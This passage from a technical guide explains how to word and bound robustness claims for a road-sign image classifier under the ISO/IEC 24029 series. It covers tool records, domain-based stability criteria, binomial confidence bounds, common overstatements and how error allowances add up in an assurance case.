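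Recompiling doesn't change the weights, but it can change the order of operations or the mathematical functions the program uses. A certificate that allows for rounding remains valid if the new program follows the same rounding rules in the same number format. A certificate for the real-number network remains true of that network, but the assessor has to check again how far the new program's outputs can differ from the network's.

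Networks that use whole-number arithmetic avoid part of this problem, because whole-number sums are the same in any order unless a number becomes too large to store. Szász and colleagues mention the closely related fixed-point arithmetic as a possible way to get proofs that hold for the deployed program.

### What to record

To show which program the certificates cover, an assessor should record:

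- the exact weights, preferably with a cryptographic fingerprint of the file, so that anyone can tell whether the deployed file is the same;
- the number format of the weights and of the intermediate sums, which may differ;
- the hardware, the compiler and the mathematical libraries, including whether they fix the order of operations;
- the verifier's version and settings, so that the assessor can identify the affected certificates if someone later finds a bug;
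- the numerical tolerance, because a verifier that treats a lead of −0.000001 as zero can report a false proof;
- the property that the verifier checked, and the proof log if there is one.

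## How an assessor can word the claim under ISO/IEC 24029

An assessor who has the certificates, a statistical bound and a record of the software can word the result using the vocabulary and rules in the ISO/IEC 24029 series, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*. ISO and IEC are international standards organisations. Part 1 (2021) is a technical report on existing methods. Part 2 (2023) covers formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving properties and include the verifiers described earlier. Part 3, on statistical methods, is still a draft.

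### What Part 2 requires of a stability claim

ISO/IEC distinguishes local robustness properties from global ones, which hold for all possible inputs. In its example of a local property, a network labels an image "car" and must give the same label to every rotation of that image by up to 5 degrees. According to ISO/IEC, a drawback of local properties is that the guarantees "do not extend to other samples in the dataset".

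Part 2 also sets rules for a stability criterion, a test of whether the network's output stays the same. The criterion has to hold over a domain, "not just for a specific set of examples" such as a validation data set. A domain is a set of possible inputs described by attributes of the environment. For a system that captures faces, the attributes might be that the face is at least 40 by 40 pixels and that more than 70% of it is visible.

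The wording seems deliberate, because ISO/IEC repeats the rule for sensitivity criteria, which limit how much an output may vary. The wording also matches the original proposal for Part 2, which recommended formal methods for properties "proven true on whole domains and not just isolated inputs".

Certified accuracy does not fit this rule easily, because it is a share of a specific set of examples. An assessor can respond in three ways.

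### Treating each ball as a domain

An assessor can most simply treat the ball around each test input as a small domain. Its attributes are the brightness values, each with a stated range, and ISO/IEC 24029 lists pixel intensity as a possible attribute of a domain. A classifier meets the stability criterion if a particular decision holds for every input in the domain. This criterion suits a ball better than the set of all road-sign photographs, because those photographs need different labels.

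On this reading, the running example has 1,000 domains. The criterion holds in 780 of them, fails in 150 (50 with a mislabelled centre and 100 with a counterexample) and is undecided in 70. The 78.0% is the share of domains that meet the criterion, not a criterion itself.

This reading is defensible but weak, because an assessor could turn any test set into a collection of domains this way, and the rule would then exclude little more than plain accuracy tests. It is more useful for comparisons, because ISO/IEC 24029 requires the networks to perform the same task and the criterion to have the same domain and objective. Two certified accuracies meet that requirement only if they come from the same test inputs, norm and radius.

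### Verifying a whole domain

If a few meaningful numbers describe the intended domain, a verifier may be able to cover all of it. ISO/IEC's example is air traffic collision avoidance, where a developer can define the valid values of each input.

Suppose the two-pixel classifier's inputs are sensor readings, and A is the right answer whenever x₁ is between 0.7 and 1 and x₂ is between 0 and 0.6. The lowest score in that rectangle is 3 × 0.7 − 4 × 0.6 + 1 = 0.7, so the classifier returns A for every input in it. This proof covers the whole domain without sampling, but somebody still has to justify the limits and the right answer. If the domain has several right answers, each needs its own region, and fixed-radius proofs cannot cover inputs on the boundaries between regions.

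ISO/IEC acknowledges that valid ranges are harder to define when individual inputs, such as pixels, have no meaning of their own. An assessor can instead sample balls around recorded images, as Dong and colleagues do, but this adds error because the recorded images may represent the input space poorly and because the assessor examines only a small share of the balls.

### Adding a statistical argument

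The third response is to describe the domain by its attributes, draw the test inputs from it at random and calculate a bound. The assessor can then claim, with 95% confidence, that an input drawn the same way has at least a 75.7% chance of being correctly classified and locally robust.

For image classifiers, the best available claim combines proofs for individual balls with a bound on how common such balls are. This combination is compatible with ISO/IEC 24029, which describes formal methods as complementary to other methods. But the result concerns only a share of the domain, so the assessor should not report that the whole domain meets a stability criterion.

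### The draft of Part 3

The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 is dated 8 December 2025. Voting on it closed on 28 April 2026, and ISO lists it as under development. According to a notice on the draft, it may change and nobody may refer to it as an International Standard. An assessor can use its methods but cannot yet cite it as a standard that the assessment meets.

In the draft, ISO/IEC calls statistical methods complementary because they can explore a wider range of conditions. It also describes methods that estimate the probability of a violation, including the splitting method of Webb and colleagues, as "not sound". An assessor who counts proofs has a stronger basis for a claim, because each success is proved and only the inference to untested inputs is statistical.

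Several of the draft's rules would improve claims based on certified accuracy. The assessment team has to set and justify its thresholds in advance, which makes it harder to choose thresholds that suit the results. Once the system is in use, the operator has to collect representative data regularly and test the system against the same thresholds.

The team also has to check each part of the domain against its own threshold. In the earlier day-and-night example, 80% of the 800 daytime images and 70% of the 200 night images pass. The exact lower bounds, each with 95% confidence, are 77.5% for daytime and 64.2% for night. If the requirement is 75% overall and 65% at night, the evidence meets the overall requirement but not the night one.

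### How a measured rate can pass when a bound fails

The draft's rule for passing is weaker. When a test applies a known perturbation, the system counts as robust if its measured failure rate is below the threshold. Similar rules set a limit on the drop in performance or the estimated probability of violation.

ISO/IEC 24029 does not require a confidence bound or a minimum number of test inputs. It mentions confidence intervals only in an example about retraining a network on resampled data. For tests of an agent's behaviour over time, it recommends a "sufficient number" of sequences but gives no figure.

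Suppose the limit on the failure rate is 5%, and 4% of the test inputs fail:

| Test inputs | Failures | Measured rate | 95% upper bound | Measured rate below 5% | Bound below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 4.0% | 8.9% | Yes | No |
| 1,000 | 40 | 4.0% | 5.2% | Yes | No |
| 2,000 | 80 | 4.0% | 4.8% | Yes | Yes |

With 100 inputs, a network with a true failure rate of 6% would pass the draft's rule about 28% of the time. If the rule instead required the upper bound to be below 5%, it would allow at most one failure, and the same network would pass about 1.5% of the time.

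An assessor can get this protection under the draft's rule by setting a low enough threshold. For 100 inputs, a threshold of 2% on the measured failure rate allows at most one failure, which keeps the upper bound below 5%.

The definition of a failure can matter just as much. For adversarial robustness, ISO/IEC suggests measuring how often the network misclassifies inputs under attacks such as projected gradient descent. If attacks find the 100 counterexamples in the running example, this rate is 15%, whereas 22% of the inputs are mislabelled or have no certificate. With a limit of 20%, the classifier passes on the first measure and fails on the second. The first measure counts all 70 inconclusive inputs as successes, so an assessor who wants to make a claim about every attack should use the second.

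### A full claim for the running example

Suppose the running example concerns a classifier of road signs, with a radius of 2/255 in the maximum norm. The claim could read:

> The assessor examined version 3.2 of the sign classifier, whose weights file has the fingerprint recorded in the annex. The domain is images of a single road sign, at least 32 by 32 pixels, taken by the front cameras of the operator's vehicles by day or night. The assessor chose 1,000 drives at random from all drives between March and May 2026, and one sign image at random from each. The developer did not use these images to train, tune or select the classifier. For each image, the assessor checked whether the classifier returns the correct label for every image within 2/255 of it in the maximum norm, with brightness measured from 0 to 1. The verifier proved this for 780 images, found counterexamples for 100 and reached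 no result for 70 within 600 seconds each. The classifier mislabelled the other 50. With 95% confidence over the choice of sample, the probability that the classifier is correct and locally robust at an image drawn in the same way is at least 75.7%. The claim assumes that the reference labels are right, that the verifier is sound and that its proofs hold for the deployed program. Reading the 75.7% as accuracy under attack also requires that no permitted change alters the true label. The claim does not cover larger changes, other kinds of change such as rotation, other cameras or retrained versions of the classifier.

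The annex would hold the tool records described earlier. Readers can use the counts to recalculate the bound or treat the 70 inconclusive inputs differently.

Drawing one image per drive avoids treating similar images as independent. It also gives every drive equal weight, however many signs the vehicle passed, so the claim refers to "an image drawn in the same way". An operator who wants a rate per sign needs a sample in which every sign has the same chance of selection.

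An assessor might shorten the claim to one sentence: "For images like those sampled, the classifier is correct and locally robust at least 75.7% of the time for changes of up to 2/255 per brightness value (95% confidence)." This sentence leaves out the assumptions, so it should appear only with a reference to the full claim.

### Three overstatements

The shortest summaries of such results tend to leave out whole steps of the argument.

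The claim "The model is 78% robust" applies a test-set result to the whole population without justification. The verifier proved robustness for 78.0% of 1,000 particular images, and the assessor can claim only 75.7% for the population. The percentage is also unclear without a norm and radius, and a reader might take it to mean that 78% of attacks fail. An accurate wording is "Correct and proved robust on 780 of 1,000 test images at 2/255 in the maximum norm."

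The claim **"No adversarial examples exist"** extends the guarantee from the certified balls to all other inputs, which no proof can do for a useful classifier. It is false in the running example, where the verifier found 100 counterexamples. In its description of formal verification, the University of York correctly limits the guarantee to the absence of adversarial examples "within a given neighbourhood of an input".

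Even within that neighbourhood, the norm matters. Cullen and colleagues give the radius that a certificate guarantees when somebody measures changes in another norm. For an input with d values, a radius of ε in the ℓp norm guarantees a radius in the ℓq norm of

ε × min(d^(1/q − 1/p), 1).

The certificates in the running example therefore guarantee a Euclidean radius of only 2/255, so they do not cover an attacker who changes a single brightness value by three steps.

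To claim that a system is "verified safe for deployment", an assessor would also have to show that the results on the sample extend to the inputs in use, that the program that runs behaves like the analysed network, and that correct labels make the system safe. The last step involves much more than robustness. For object detection, Dong and colleagues also require the system to locate each object accurately, recognise it in time and keep track of it afterwards. A vehicle that correctly labels a stop sign but places it in the wrong lane may still cause an accident.

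The word "verified" also suggests that the work is finished. Cullen and colleagues point out that assessment is continuous under established frameworks for information security and AI risk. It would be more accurate to say that the certificates support one part of the safety argument, for a named version and period.

### Which premises are proved, estimated or judged

An assurance case is a structured argument in which evidence or further claims support each claim. In Dong and colleagues' assurance case, the claim about the classifier is that, with a stated confidence, its probability of misclassifying the next input in a way that affects safety is below a required limit. Each input is the image in which an object first appears, so that successive inputs can be treated as independent.

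Dong and colleagues write the modelling assumptions as side-claims, each of which needs its own justification. The assessor can do the same with the premises of the running example:

| Premise | Basis | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier returns one label throughout each of 780 balls, and it is correct at the centre | Proved, given a sound verifier and correct reference labels | Verifier results |
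| At least 75.7% of images drawn in the same way are correct and locally robust | Estimated | Random sample and exact binomial bound |
| Permitted changes rarely alter the true label | Estimated, with some judgement | People's review of altered images |
| The verifier is sound and its proofs hold for the deployed program | Mostly judged | Attacks on certified inputs, a second verifier, tool records |
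| Images in use resemble the sample | Mostly judged | Operating logs and monitoring |
| The required rate makes the system safe enough | Judged | Hazard analysis |

Only the first premise can be proved, and its proof depends on the fourth. The last premise depends on facts outside the classifier. Dong and colleagues derive the required limit by analysing how the whole system could cause harm. To decide how much risk is acceptable, they suggest principles such as requiring the system to be at least as safe as a human or a system without AI.

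### How the error allowances add

The assessor has to keep allowances that reduce the claimed rate separate from allowances for the chance that a step of the argument is wrong. If a permitted change may alter the true label for 1% of inputs, a claim of 75% falls to 74%. If there is a 5% chance that an unlucky sample produces a false bound, confidence in the claim is 95%, and another step with a 1% chance of being wrong lowers that confidence to 94%.

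Suppose the assessor wants to claim a minimum accuracy in use under any attack within the radius, and chooses these allowances:

| Step | Reduction in the rate | Chance that the step is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| From 78.0% of the sample to the population | 2.6 points | 3% |
| True label changes within the radius | 1.0 point | 1% |
| Faults in the verifier or the deployed program | None | 2% |
| Difference between the sample and use | 2.0 points | 4% |
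| Total | 5.6 points | 10% |

The first row uses the exact binomial bound with a 3% error allowance, which gives 75.4%. For the second row, reviewers look at altered versions of 500 randomly chosen test images and find none whose true label has changed. With a 1% error allowance, this puts the share of images whose true label can change below 1%, provided the reviewers saw the alterations most likely to change a label. In the last two steps, both percentages in the right-hand column and the 2-point limit on the effect of the shift are the assessor's own judgement.

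The claimed accuracy is then 78.0 − 5.6 = 72.4%, and the chance that at least one step is wrong is at most 10%. This bound is the sum of the steps' error chances and holds even if the errors are related, so the 500 reviewed images can come from the same 1,000 that the verifier checked. For certificates based on noise, the assessor would also subtract α from the rate.

The 10% total mixes two kinds of probability. The 3% and 1% come from random sampling, and anyone can check the calculation, while the 2% and 4% are judgments that another assessor might reasonably double. It is therefore better to report 96% confidence for the statistical steps and list the judged allowances separately than to report only "90% confidence".

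The allowances can decide whether a system meets a requirement. If the requirement is 75% accuracy under attack, the 72.4% that the full argument supports falls short, even though the bound is 75.7%. If longer runs then prove 30 of the 70 inconclusive inputs robust, the sample rate rises to 81.0% and the bound with a 3% error allowance rises to 78.5%. The claimed accuracy after the other reductions is then 75.5%, which meets the requirement.
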